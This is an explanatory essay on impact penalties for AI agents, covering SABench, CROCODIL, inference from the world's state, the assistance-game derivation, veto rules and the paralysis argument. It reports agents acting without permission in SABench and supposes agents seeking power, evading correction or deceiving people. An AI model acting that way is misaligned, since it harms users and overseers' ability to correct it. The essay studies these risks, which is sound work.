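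In SABench, models acted without asking first in 38.8% of the ambiguous runs, even though their standard instructions already required them to ask when a request was ambiguous. On 115 of the riskier tasks, the experimenters then tried a stricter instruction to stop and ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user had not named. Unauthorised changes fell by 52% to 71% in the three models tested, but the share of runs that met the goal also fell, by 13 to 17 percentage points. Some of this drop may come from the test itself, because it does not continue the conversation after the agent asks a question, whereas a real user could have approved the action.

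AI companies give similar guidance in the documents that describe how their models should behave. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks for special caution before potentially destructive actions and says that the moment just before such an action is usually the best time to pause for human confirmation. If Claude objects to a task, Anthropic wants it to raise concerns or decline, not take drastic action on its own initiative. In its Model Spec before the October 2026 revision, OpenAI told models to weigh side effects against the needs of the task and to prefer steps that are easy to reverse. Such guidance resembles an impact penalty without a formula, since the model has to judge both the size of the impact and how much it matters. A model can therefore recognise an unusual danger that no impact measure includes, but nobody can derive a bound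 from its judgement, and SABench shows how often models act against a much simpler instruction.

### Training a language model with an impact penalty

Researchers have trained a large language model with an explicit penalty on change, though only for editing code. Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, first found that models make larger edits than they need to, especially to code that another model wrote. They then trained Olmo3 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, using the reward

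$$R = R_{\text{sim}} \times R_{\text{exec}}$$

$R_{\text{sim}}$ shrinks as the model changes more characters and lines of the original function, and $R_{\text{exec}}$ depends on whether the edited program builds and passes its tests. Because the reward multiplies the two instead of subtracting a penalty, a small edit earns a high reward only if it also works, which guards against the inaction trap.

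The training halved the size of the model's edits. The edited programs also built and passed their tests more often, except when the original code was Olmo3 7B's own. The edits were still smaller when both the trained and the untrained model passed every test, so the reduction did not come from attempting less of the task. An instruction to make the smallest possible edit had not worked consistently in this setting, where the task was to make requested changes to a program rather than fix isolated bugs.

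The baseline is the code as the model received it. Nobody else edits the function in the meantime, so the code would also have been in this state if the model had done nothing, and the starting-state and inaction baselines are the same. The deviation measure is a form of raw distance, so it reflects the size of an edit rather than its importance. Changing a safety threshold from 100 to 900 alters one character, while giving a variable a clearer name throughout a function may alter dozens. The penalty for the dangerous edit would be very small, so the tests would have to catch it.

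Zhu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to teach a model to make smaller repairs. On kinds of fault absent from training, it repaired 78% of the programs and changed only about 5% more of the code than necessary. Training on worked examples was less successful because the model overfitted to the kinds of fault it had seen.

These experiments show that a language model can learn to change less and still complete its task, at least when the task is confined to one function. They don't test a model that acts over many steps while other people are acting too. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* comes closer to that setting with a penalty modelled on attainable utility preservation, but applies it when a language-model agent chooses among actions, not during training. Developers commonly penalise a model during training for departing from a base policy, but this limits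 unusual behaviour rather than its effects on the world. There seems to be no published case of a language model trained with a penalty on attainable utility or relative reachability, so the evidence on how those measures work in training comes from small gridworlds and SafeLife.

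## When the ideal reward is unknown

A designer can use the bound behind the impact penalty without writing down the ideal reward, but needs a value for $k$, the proxy's largest error per unit of deviation. Choosing that value requires some idea of what the ideal reward might be. If a single ideal reward exists but nobody can state it, the designer can only assign probabilities to the candidates, and the case for a penalty depends on those probabilities.

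### The symmetry problem

A designer may be so uncertain that every candidate reward is exactly as likely as its opposite, the same reward with every sign reversed. If the proxy also gives no information about which candidate is right, every option has an expected gain of zero. For example, the reckless option from the original argument might lose 20 units of ideal reward, but it is just as likely to gain 20. A penalty can change which option the agent chooses, but not the expected gain.

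Stuart Armstrong's post *Simplified preferences needed simplified preferences* shows how strange it would be to have perfectly symmetrical beliefs about the ideal reward. An AI has four possible outputs. Three turn on a green, red or blue light, and the fourth either turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war. Starting the war seems like the high-impact choice, but it is the cautious one under a goal that gives an astronomically bad score to a yellow light in that room. Armstrong calls this a stupid goal. A designer with perfectly symmetrical beliefs couldn't agree, because for every goal that scored the war badly, an equally likely one would score it well.

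Now suppose the designer knows a little more. On average, each unit of proxy gain brings $c$ units of ideal reward, and each unit of deviation costs $\ell$ units:

$$\mathbb{E}[G] = c\,\hat G - \ell D$$

An agent maximises expected true gain if its penalty strength is $\ell/c$. With $c = 0.5$ and $\ell = 1$, the best strength is 2. The careful option, with a proxy gain of 5 and a deviation of 1, then has an expected true gain of 1.5. The reckless option, with a proxy gain of 8 and a deviation of 6, has an expected true loss of 2. But if deviations are as likely to help as to harm, $\ell$ is zero and the best strength is also zero. The expected true gain is then 2.5 for the careful option and 4 for the reckless one, so a penalty that made the agent choose the careful option would reduce the expected true gain by 1.5.

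If the ideal reward ranks risks as well as outcomes, it already gives losses their proper weight. A cautious designer who says that a loss of 20 matters more than a gain of 20 is then adding a further value judgement. Designers also add it when they judge the penalty by the worst case the bound allows, but not when they use expected value. To defend the penalty on average, they need some reason to think that deviations usually do harm.

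### A world already arranged for people

People have spent a long time arranging their surroundings to suit themselves, so the state of the world contains information about what they want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses this information to learn rewards. In one example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the way. The robot can still infer that she probably wants the vase unbroken, because it is intact even though she has been walking around the room.

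Suppose Alice would have a 10% chance of breaking the vase on each walk if she didn't care about it. The chance of finding it whole after 50 walks would then be about 0.5%. If she took care to avoid it, the chance would be close to 100%, and if she wanted it broken, close to zero. The intact vase is therefore strong evidence that she wants it whole. The carpet in the same room doesn't show whether she likes walking on it, because it would look the same either way. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a carpet that does carry information, because its pristine condition means people must have deliberately kept off it.

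To make the inference, the robot assumes that Alice usually chooses actions that earn her more reward. For each candidate reward $\theta$, it adds up the probabilities of all the past courses of events $\tau$ that could have led to the present state $s_0$:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

It picks the candidate that makes the present state most likely and adds it, suitably weighted, to the reward that Alice specified.

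Shah and colleagues compared this method with two impact penalties in small grids. One penalised changes to the features of the starting state, and the other was relative reachability with an inaction baseline:

| Test | Specified reward only | Starting-state penalty | Relative reachability | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to the door | Breaks it | Avoids it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
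| Toy train running on a track | Breaks it | Breaks it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Apples to pick, with no reward specified | Fails | Fails | Fails | Picks them |
| Train needs a battery, and the reward covers this | Succeeds | Only with a weak penalty | Only with a weak penalty | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, but the reward omits this | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Breaks it | Avoids it | Avoids it | Breaks it |

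The starting-state penalty made the robot break the train immediately to stop it from moving. In the battery tests, both penalties counted using up a battery as damage, although Alice had already used one to keep the train running. Shah and colleagues point out that doing nothing is an appealing baseline because the starting state already suits people, but that a penalty blocks good changes along with bad ones.

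The last test favours the penalties. Alice's shortest route never went near the vase, so its survival was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot using the inference method walked through the vase. The penalties protected the vase because they apply without evidence about vases in particular. The inference method also protected it when the robot didn't know where Alice had started, because the inference then included routes on which she could have broken the vase.

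The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. It learns little if it assumes too short a time, and if it assumes too long, it still learns what to leave alone but becomes worse at learning what to do. For example, if it assumes she has been acting for 100 steps and she has picked only two apples, it would take that as a sign that she doesn't much want apples. So the state of the world seems to be better evidence about side effects than about tasks.

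These experiments gave the robot a perfect model of its surroundings and a hand-written list of features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with learned versions. Its agent reproduced a skill in the physics simulator MuJoCo after seeing a single state from a policy that performed the skill optimally. The state of an ordinary house, though, shows what its owners want much less clearly.

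People did not create all of the world's good features. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which their method would not recognise as something people want. They consider this limitation unimportant for household robots but possibly important for more capable systems. An impact penalty would protect the oxygen if its measure of impact included changes in oxygen levels.

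### Baseline value and orthogonal value

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues propose measuring how much the present arrangement of the world is worth by comparing its baseline value with an orthogonal value. The baseline value is the expected ideal reward if nobody deploys an agent, and the orthogonal value is the expected ideal reward from a course of events unrelated to what people want. Many courses of events fit that description, so the paper uses the one whose probabilities take the shortest computer program to specify.

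Their example is a 48-by-48 grid whose edges wrap around. The ideal reward is highest near a "seek" square and lowest near an "avoid" square. The designer doesn't know where either square is, and each is equally likely to be anywhere. The average reward of every square is therefore exactly zero, which makes this a pure case of the symmetry problem.

The grid's history breaks the symmetry. Past human activity has usually brought the starting state within about ten squares of the seek square. If nobody deploys an agent, the state moves one square closer on 80% of steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the baseline value is about 7.8, and no course of events could be worth more than 10. The orthogonal value is 0. So a designer who doesn't know which squares are good still has reason not to interfere with the state.

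About 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from the quality of the starting state, and the other 3.7 from the improvements people later make. An agent that froze the grid at the start would keep the 4.1 and lose the 3.7. This supports measuring impact against what would have happened without the agent, instead of against the starting state.

The grid also shows how harm grows with deviation. Suppose the undisturbed state has reached the seek square, where the reward averages about 0.96. If an agent moves the state five squares away, the average falls to 0.56, and at ten squares it is 0.09. At 15 squares it is slightly below zero, as bad as an arbitrary square or a little worse. The average loss is at most about 0.09 per square, so distance limits the expected loss much as premise 3 requires. But Marklund and colleagues designed the grid so that nearby squares have similar rewards, and states that are close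 under a real deviation measure may not.

The gap between the two values can also reverse. If the starting state were near the avoid square and human activity kept moving it closer, every sign would flip and the baseline value would be −7.8. An arbitrary change would then be an improvement on average. Marklund and colleagues call such cases contrived, which seems right for the world as a whole but less convincing for particular jobs, because people often deploy an agent when something has already gone wrong. For example, a firefighting robot starts work when a building is already close to destruction and the fire is bringing it closer.

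They also discuss the computer game Minecraft, in which a player might spend years building a city out of blocks. A random arrangement of a billion blocks would almost certainly contain no city, and none of the giant spider-shaped buildings that a designer with a phobia might dread. So a large, aimless change tends to destroy what people have made without producing the opposite of what they want. By contrast, an agent that pressed keys at random would hardly alter the city, and the result would be only slightly worse than the baseline.

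An agent with a wrong reward still pursues a goal, so it might finish the city sooner or pursue something worse than rubble. Large changes are dangerous when they have no connection with human wishes, as the comparison with orthogonal value shows, but a proxy usually has some connection. How much the penalty should restrain the agent therefore depends on how informative the proxy is (the $c$ in the earlier formula) and how good the baseline is.

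### An ideal reward that someone reveals later

Symmetrical beliefs can still justify caution if the agent will learn the ideal reward later. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) models this as an assistance game, in which a person and an agent both want to maximise a reward that only the person knows. The agent learns nothing about the reward until a random time, when the person tells it the whole reward. The paper's everyday example is a restaurant that has to prepare for a range of orders before any customer arrives.

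Suppose the person reveals the reward $R$ at step $t$. From then on, the agent follows the best policy for $R$ and earns its optimal value, $V^*_R(s_t)$. Before that, the agent's choices can't depend on $R$, so only the average reward $\bar R$ over all the candidates matters. If $\bar V(s)$ is the average of $V^*_R(s)$ over the candidates, the expected return is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^i\,\bar R(s_i) + \gamma^t\,\bar V(s_t)$$

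Now suppose that the person has a chance $p$ of revealing the reward at each step, starting with step 1. The agent is still waiting at step $i$ with probability $(1-p)^i$, and it learns the reward at exactly step $t$ with probability $(1-p)^{t-1}p$. Weighting the terms by these probabilities and collecting them gives, apart from a constant,

$$\sum_{i}\big((1-p)\gamma\big)^i\left[\bar R(s_i) + \frac{p}{1-p}\,\bar V(s_i)\right]$$

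The agent can't affect the state $s_i^{\varnothing}$ that the world would have reached without its actions. Subtracting that state's value therefore doesn't change which policy is best, and the expression in brackets becomes

$$\bar R(s_i) - \frac{p}{1-p}\Big(\bar V(s_i^{\varnothing}) - \bar V(s_i)\Big)$$

This has the form of an impact penalty. The average reward replaces the proxy, the baseline is inaction, and the deviation is the average loss in what the agent could achieve once it knew the reward. The penalty strength is $p/(1-p)$, the odds that the agent learns the reward at the next step. If the designers expect to correct the agent after 11 steps on average, $p$ is 1/11 and the strength is 0.1.

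The vase example shows how this avoids the symmetry problem. Suppose there are two equally likely ideal rewards. Under one, a whole vase earns 1 per step and a broken vase loses 1, and under the other these values are reversed. Before the agent knows which is right, both states are worth zero on average. But once it learns the ideal reward, it can choose to keep or break a whole vase, while it cannot repair a broken one. With a discount factor of 0.99, having that choice is worth about 99 units at that point. Even if $p$ is only 1%, the penalty for having broken the vase is about 1 per step.

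Turner and colleagues prove that when every state has the same average reward, the agent should keep its options as valuable as possible. The same is true of a perfectly patient agent, because the reward it earns before the true reward function is revealed makes no difference in the long run. This supports penalizing the agent for losing options, but not for deviation itself, since moving the vase to another table loses almost no value if the agent can move it back.

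The argument gets weaker as the agent becomes less likely to learn the ideal reward. As $p$ approaches zero, so does the penalty strength, and an agent that will never learn the ideal reward can do no better than maximise the average. (Turner and colleagues write that the strength grows without limit in this case, but their formula gives the opposite.) The argument also doesn't cover harm that leaves every option open. If an agent causes someone a day of pain followed by a complete recovery, $\bar V$ may not change. The pain counts only through $\bar R$, and under symmetrical beliefs $\bar R$ doesn't distinguish pain from pleasure.

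Another danger of telling an agent to value its options is that this can encourage it to acquire power, because the formula gives credit for gaining options. In the model, the person reveals the reward whatever the agent does, but Turner and colleagues warn that a real agent might prevent people from correcting it or go where they can't easily reach it.

### Testing an agent against rewards it didn't know

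Turner and colleagues tested whether an existing penalty, attainable utility preservation, does well by this standard. They used the grid with a crate that can get stuck in a corner and the grid with a person the agent can bump into. The agent acted for ten steps without knowing the true reward, then switched to the best policy for it. They compared its score with that of an agent trained without a penalty:

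| True reward | Crate grid | Person grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random rewards | Penalised agent better on 78% | Penalised agent better on 49% |
| Reward for the goal, with a cost for the side effect | 472 higher | 495 higher |
| The exact opposite of that reward | 2 lower | 20 lower |

The last two rows directly test the symmetrical case. A designer who thought the intended reward and its opposite equally likely would expect the penalised agent to outscore the unpenalised one by 235 units in the crate grid and 237.5 in the person grid. The unpenalised agent had already caused the side effect by the time it learned the reward, while the penalised agent could still cause or avoid it, so it lost only a little when the side effect turned out to be desirable.

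The results with random rewards are weaker. In the person grid, the penalised agent did better only about half the time, with a mean advantage of 1.2 and a median of about zero. Turner and colleagues were unsure why the two grids differed. They also drew these rewards the same way as the penalty's auxiliary goals, so the results don't show what happens when the true reward is of a different kind.

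The experiments didn't test the derived objective. Turner and colleagues tried a penalty without the absolute value, which penalized the agent for an average gain in ability and rewarded it for an average loss. This is the reverse of what the derivation recommends, yet it didn't change the agent's behavior in either grid, so these grids are too simple to show which form of the penalty is right.

### Preparing for a future task

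Krakovna and colleagues had reached a similar objective in 2020 from a different starting point. In their method, the agent finishes its current task and then receives an unknown new one in the same surroundings. Until the task ends, it earns a bonus at each step of

$$\beta(1-\gamma)\sum_i F(i)\,V_i^*(s)$$

where $F(i)$ is the probability of future task $i$, $V_i^*(s)$ is how well the agent could do that task from state $s$, and $\beta$ sets the importance of the future. The factor $1-\gamma$ is the chance that the current task ends at a given step. Each future task consists of reaching one particular state, and all states are equally likely to be the goal. Turner and colleagues treat this, to an approximation, as a special case of their own result.

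An older bonus rewards the agent for being able to return to the starting state, which amounts to preparing for only one future task. Like the unreachability measure, it stops restraining the agent after one irreversible step. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in grids where the agent irreversibly collects coins and can get boxes stuck along the way. With this bonus, the agent caused two side effects in the two-box grid and three in the three-box grid, the same as with no bonus. The future-task bonus reduced this to zero in the two-box grid. The exact calculation ran out of memory in the three-box grid, but when a neural network estimated the bonus, the agent averaged 0.53 side effects with two boxes and 1.04 with three.

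Krakovna and colleagues' objective differs from the 2022 objective mainly in its baseline. It gives no credit for options that the agent wouldn't have had by default, which removes the incentive to take a customer's sushi. The prospect of a later correction to the reward doesn't justify this restriction, because an agent that had taken the sushi would do better if the ideal reward turned out to involve it. The restriction makes sense only if the default course of events is acceptable, which is a claim that the world has already been arranged to suit people. Where the default isn't acceptable, the restriction also removes any credit for saving a patient who would otherwise die.

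Both methods measure what the agent can do, which may differ from what people can do. *Be Considerate* (2021) describes the future-task bonus as depending on the agent's own ability to complete possible tasks. A tall robot could put its owner's medicine on a high shelf where the robot can still reach it for any future task but the owner cannot.

### From many goals to the one that matters

An agent that doesn't know the ideal reward can only preserve its ability to achieve other goals and hope that this protects the ideal one too. In their 2019 paper on attainable utility preservation, Turner and colleagues argue that it often will, even if the ideal reward isn't among the auxiliary goals. For example, breaking a factory's expensive equipment interferes with every goal that needs the equipment, probably including the unknown correct one. They point out that if goals were unrelated, designers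 would have to generate an enormous number at random to find one that discouraged side effects, but five were enough in the crate grid.

A simple calculation shows what this inference needs. Suppose an action reduces the agent's ability to achieve the ideal reward by $L$, and that a fraction $f$ of the auxiliary goals lose at least as much. A penalty that averages the size of the change over all the goals will then measure at least $fL$. Turning this round,

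$$L \le \frac{\text{measured deviation}}{f}$$

If a tenth of the goals are affected as badly as the ideal reward, the true loss is at most ten times the measured loss, and a penalty strength of 10 is enough to cover it. If only one goal in a billion is affected, the strength has to be a billion, and the agent will probably do nothing. If no goal is affected, no strength is enough. The designer needs a set of goals in which a reasonable share would be harmed whenever the ideal reward was, but doesn't need to know the ideal reward itself.

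Random goals can fail this test, since most would concern air molecules if the agent's description of the world included them. A single goal did succeed in SafeLife, which Turner and colleagues called "rather surprising", but *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* explains that the compression network made that goal structured and easy to learn. Its success is not a counterexample, because the goal was random only in that nobody chose it by hand.

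Contributors to a 2019 online discussion, *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, considered how to choose better goals. Victoria Krakovna suggested that limiting what the agent perceives might filter out air molecules, but noted that it could also hide a poisonous gas. She also noted that Shah and colleagues' method in effect learns an impact measure from the starting state, with no further human input. The present state of the world would then determine which options are worth preserving. Turner and colleagues proposed in 2019 that an agent could reuse goals from its earlier jobs, and Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2020 that the distribution of future tasks could be learned from human feedback.

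Daniel Filan objected in the same discussion that once people have supplied this much information, designers could learn the reward and do without the penalty. According to Armstrong's post, however, choosing a suitable set of goals is strictly easier than specifying the ideal reward, because the same set can serve many candidates for it. For example, "Don't smash vases, and ignore the air currents" is good advice under most of them. Armstrong still expects this choice to be much harder than the rest of the problem. Rohin Shah was more hopeful in his reply to the post, arguing that an AI that describes the world in natural terms may never treat hatred of yellow lights as a serious goal, and that engineers often get decent results on problems with no general solution.

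Shah's optimism seems reasonable for a household robot, since most of what could go wrong would interfere with many ordinary tasks. It seems less reasonable for a system that could affect a whole society. People may also value not being deceived and making their own decisions, and an agent could deceive them or take over their decisions without making any physical state harder to reach. If the set of goals covered only the positions of objects, $f$ would be zero for such values.

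The argument from later correction also assumes that people will eventually give the agent the ideal reward. In practice they are more likely to replace one proxy with another. If the new proxy is closer to the ideal, the options the agent has preserved still have some value, though less than in Turner and colleagues' model. If it is no closer, the agent will use those options to pursue another wrong goal.

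## When people disagree about the ideal reward

Assigning probabilities to candidate rewards helps less when the agent's actions affect several people who want different things. If one person gains and another loses, both effects are real, and no later discovery will show that the loss didn't matter.

Disagreement can take three forms. People may have different ideal rewards. Even after long reflection, one person might want a new road while another wants to keep the woodland it would run through. People may also know what everyone wants but disagree about how to combine those wants, for example whether to add up everyone's gains or put the worst-off person first. Or there may be no fact about which reward or method is right, in which case reflection will never settle the matter.

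In each case the designer has to satisfy several rewards instead of one. A natural extension of the impact penalty is to require that the AI leave nobody worse off, by any of these rewards, than if it had done nothing.

### A guarantee for everyone

Suppose an energy grid can't meet peak demand, and nine power cuts in ten fall on Nadia's district while one in ten falls on Carl's. An agent could share the cuts equally. Let this be the careful option from the original three-option example, now worth 4 to Nadia and −1 to Carl, and let the reckless option cost each of them 20:

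| Option | Proxy gain | Deviation | Gain to Nadia | Gain to Carl | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful (share the cuts) | 5 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Reckless | 8 | 6 | −20 | −20 | −40 |

At the old penalty strength of 4.67, the careful option scores 0.33, so the agent chooses it and shares the cuts. The guarantee holds for Nadia but not for Carl, who loses 1. Measured by Carl's reward, the proxy overrates the careful option by 6 units for one unit of deviation, so the guarantee covers him only at a strength of 6 or more. At that strength the careful option scores −1 at best, so the agent does nothing and the total gain of 3 is lost.

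The same thing happens in general. Let $G_i$ be person $i$'s true gain from an option, and let $k_i$ be the smallest number for which $\hat G - G_i \le k_i D$ holds for every option. To protect everyone, the penalty strength $\lambda$ must be at least as large as the largest $k_i$. If an option makes any person $i$ worse off, then

$$\hat G - \lambda D \;\le\; \hat G - k_i D \;\le\; G_i \;<\; 0$$

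so the agent prefers to do nothing. A penalty strong enough to protect everyone therefore gives everyone a veto. It can also block options that harm nobody, because it applies the worst rate of overrating to every option. Adding a person to the group can raise the largest $k_i$ but can never lower it.

Economists call a change that benefits someone and harms nobody a Pareto improvement. Even an agent that knew everyone's gains exactly would find few Pareto improvements for a large group. If each person independently has a 1% chance of losing from a change, the chance that nobody loses is about 90% for ten people, 37% for a hundred and 0.004% for a thousand.

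Compensation would help. If Nadia gave Carl something worth 2 to each of them, Nadia would gain 2 overall and Carl would gain 1. But this requires something they both value and can transfer, and Carl has a reason to exaggerate the loss. It also makes Nadia compensate Carl for ending an arrangement that was already treating her district badly.

The rule is hardest on people in Nadia's position because it protects what each person already has, however much or little that is. Helping someone badly served by the current arrangement usually makes somebody else worse off, and the rule prevents that help even if a comfortable person would lose only a little.

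### Time to decide

The best defence of the rule is that the people affected should decide, not the agent's designer. An agent that shares the cuts because its designer adds up gains imposes one disputed answer on everybody. Carl might accept losing a vote on the town council but object to losing to a machine whose designers nobody elected. Armstrong's early hope was that reduced impact would give people time to correct errors. Small changes also leave them time to argue and then decide for themselves.

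This defence works better for changes that are hard to undo. Suppose the council needs a year to judge whether sharing the cuts does 3 units of net good a year or 3 units of net harm, and the chance of a favourable verdict is 80%. Over ten years, the expected value is 18 if the council imposes the change permanently now, 21.6 if it waits for the verdict, and 23.4 if it shares the cuts for a trial year and then follows the verdict. The value of having time to decide is therefore a reason to keep changes reversible, and often to try them.

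A trial isn't neutral either, because people may come to prefer whatever they have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes an experiment in which students received a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could then swap. About 90% kept what they had been given. After a year of shared cuts, people may defend sharing for the same reason they now defend the old arrangement. Waiting has a similar effect, since it gives them another year to get used to the old arrangement.

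Delay also affects people differently. Each year of debate leaves Nadia 4 units worse off and Carl 1 unit better off, so Carl has a reason to prolong it.

In an emergency, help that comes late can be useless. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, built a small grid based on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns its task reward by reaching a goal square, and smashing a vat is an irreversible side effect. In four versions of the grid, somebody is trapped in a vat. With a side-effect penalty added to the task reward, the agent rescued that person in at most 0.3% of episodes. With an empathy term added as well, it did so in at least 99.5%.

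In one version, the occupied vat stood on the shortest route to the goal. An agent with no penalty smashed the vat to get past, accidentally rescuing the person inside 98.7% of the time. The penalty cut this to 0.3%. The empathy term has the agent imagine itself in the other's position, which is a good guide when the other is stuck in a vat but less useful when people want different things.

### Testing for status quo bias

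Bostrom and Ord's reversal test checks whether someone favours the present state of affairs merely because it is the present one. If a person thinks that both increasing and decreasing some quantity would be bad, they should explain why its current value is the best. Few values of a quantity are better than all the values near them, so it would be a coincidence if the current one were. Bostrom and Ord devised the test for debates about enhancing human intelligence, but it applies to any quantity that can vary continuously.

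The veto rule does badly on this test. Nadia's district now takes nine in ten cuts. Carl would veto a smaller share and Nadia a larger one, so the share stays at nine in ten. If it had started at six in ten or three in ten, it would have stayed there too. The rule's defenders can't say that nine in ten is the best share, because the rule doesn't involve comparing the shares on their merits.

Asking people what they want may not solve the problem. Bostrom and Ord cite a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2% chose the combination they already had and 5.7% chose the other group's. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3% chose their existing combination and 5.8% chose the more reliable group's. Some of these customers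 may have had good reasons, but it is very unlikely that both groups already had service so close to their ideal by chance. A designer who learned ideal rewards from such answers would build some attachment to the baseline into the rewards themselves.

A second version, the double reversal test, uses a temporary disturbance. Suppose a fault is about to push Nadia's share from nine cuts in ten to all ten. Engineers install a switch that sends one cut in ten to Carl's district, which keeps Nadia's share at nine. Later the fault disappears, so Nadia's share will fall to eight if the switch stays in place. If it would be perverse to remove the switch just to return her share to nine, there is a strong case that installing it would have been good even without the fault.

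Bostrom and Ord explain that the test uses "status quo" to mean both the current value and whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. These meanings correspond to the starting-state and inaction baselines, and each gives a strange result here. Under the starting-state baseline, the agent installs the switch but later removes it, because Nadia's share must stay at nine. Under the inaction baseline, the agent never installs the switch, because Carl would be worse off than if the fault had run its course.

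The present value can pass the test if there is a good reason for it. Bostrom and Ord discuss several such reasons:

- Adaptation may have brought a quantity close to its best value, as with the size of the human heart relative to the body. The argument that people have arranged the world to suit themselves is of this kind, but it is weaker where some of them did most of the arranging.
- Changing over may cost more than the new arrangement is worth, which might justify the United States in keeping its old units of measurement.
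- The change may be risky. This counts against it only if the possible losses, weighted by their probabilities, exceed the possible gains.

None of these reasons supports a veto in every case. Applying them requires estimating costs and benefits, which the veto rule does not do.

Bostrom and Ord limit their test to judgements about consequences and leave open whether other moral constraints apply. Someone could concede that sharing the cuts would have better results and still believe that the agent has no right to make Carl worse off. That position depends on a moral difference between harming Carl and failing to help Nadia.

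### Harm and the do-nothing world

Many philosophers hold that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. On that view, the agent would merely allow Nadia's power cuts but would itself cause Carl's extra cuts. The do-nothing world then matters morally because it separates what the agent causes from what would have happened anyway.

How well it fills that role depends on what harm is. On the counterfactual account, an act harms someone only if they would have been better off without it. The veto rule makes the same comparison. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) describes a problem case for this account. A dictator offers to buy weapons from you to use against civilians, and will buy them from a competitor if you refuse. The civilians are no worse off if you sell, so on this account you haven't harmed them. An agent whose baseline is the world where it does nothing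 would incur no penalty for the deaths either.

On a causal account, an act is instead harmful if it helped cause the harm, so the sale counts as harmful. This account can also cover people who would not otherwise have existed. A policy that changes who is born can't make those people worse off than they would have been without it, so the veto rule doesn't protect them even if the policy leaves them a ruined world.

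The disadvantage of a causal account is that someone has to decide which of the many causes of a harm count as doing the harm. Overseers can't find out how an agent judges this just by watching it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that behaviour alone does not reveal how harmful an AI system takes its own decisions to be.

Staying still can also be a way of doing harm. MacAskill and Mogensen borrow an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett in which an earthquake throws you on top of someone who will suffocate unless you move. If you stay there, you have done more than let that person die. In another case, Henry is lying in a sealed room where dust will settle on a circuit and set off a bomb unless he moves. It seems natural to say that Henry merely allows the resulting death. MacAskill and Mogensen are unsure exactly what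 makes the two cases different.

An agent that already operates the grid seems closer to the person lying on someone's chest. It sends the power cuts to Nadia's district each evening, and if it carries on, it is hard to say that it only allows them. So the claim that doing nothing is innocent is weakest for systems already in control, where it is also hard to define what the world would be like if the system did nothing.

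### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that the distinction between doing and allowing harm, if taken seriously, would forbid almost all action.

The argument begins with an ordinary drive to buy milk. It delays other drivers by a few seconds, which over time changes when some couples conceive and therefore which children are born. Some of those children will grow up to cause fatal road accidents, while other fatal accidents will be avoided because the people who would have caused them were never born. The numbers of accidents caused and avoided both grow with each generation, and nobody can tell in advance which will be larger.

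The argument then adds three moral claims: doing harm is worse than allowing it, reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to provide an equally large benefit, and providing a benefit yourself is no better than letting it happen. MacAskill and Mogensen illustrate the result with a pair of enchanted dice. If you roll them, you receive a dollar, but a low roll saves a life and a high roll kills someone. Most people who accept the three claims would refuse to roll. Driving to the shop is much the same gamble with many more lives at stake, so people who accept the claims should stay at home and move as little as possible.

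A penalised agent can meet the same problem. Suppose that, compared with doing nothing, an action has a direct benefit of $g$ and also causes $b$ benefits and $h$ harms of one unit each in the distant future. If the agent gives harms a weight $w$ greater than 1, the action scores

$$g + b - wh$$

With 1,000 benefits, 1,000 harms and a weight of only 1.1 on harms, the agent acts only if the direct benefit exceeds 100. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the argument notes that slightly good distant effects on balance would not help much. With 1,050 benefits, for example, the direct benefit still has to exceed 50. The veto rule is the extreme case, in which a single harm outweighs everything else.

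MacAskill and Mogensen regard this conclusion as absurd and offer the argument as a reason to reject or revise one of its premises. The simplest reply is that effects nobody could foresee don't matter morally. James Lenman took this view in 2000, while arguing that such effects leave consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, with no idea what to do. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that no fixed threshold of probability can separate the effects that matter from those that don't. Suppose pressing a button brings you a small benefit but has a chance, just below the threshold, of killing one person. If you then learn that it has the same chance of killing a million people, you obviously have to reconsider. The probability has to be considered together with the size of the harm, so the distant effects count again.

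In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives a different answer to Lenman, which is that an act's distant effects cancel in expectation, because there is no more reason to link the act with the good effects than with the bad ones. The effects don't fade away, and they don't actually cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, the total will typically be about 80 in one direction or the other. Greaves accepts that the argument for cancelling in expectation does not cover every case. Cancelling in expectation is enough for an agent that weighs gains and losses equally, but not for one that gives losses extra weight.

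Such an agent can avoid this problem by calculating the expected effect on each person separately. The drive is as likely to help any given stranger as to hurt them, so nobody is worse off in expectation, and the driver gets the milk. Comparing probabilities instead of particular futures was also the most promising response to chaotic effects on the weather.

MacAskill and Mogensen reject this reply because of an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance whose AI will prevent the driver from stopping for a pedestrian if running that person over would save more patients on board. Everyone in the town might have a better chance of survival with this ambulance, yet it seems wrong to use it.

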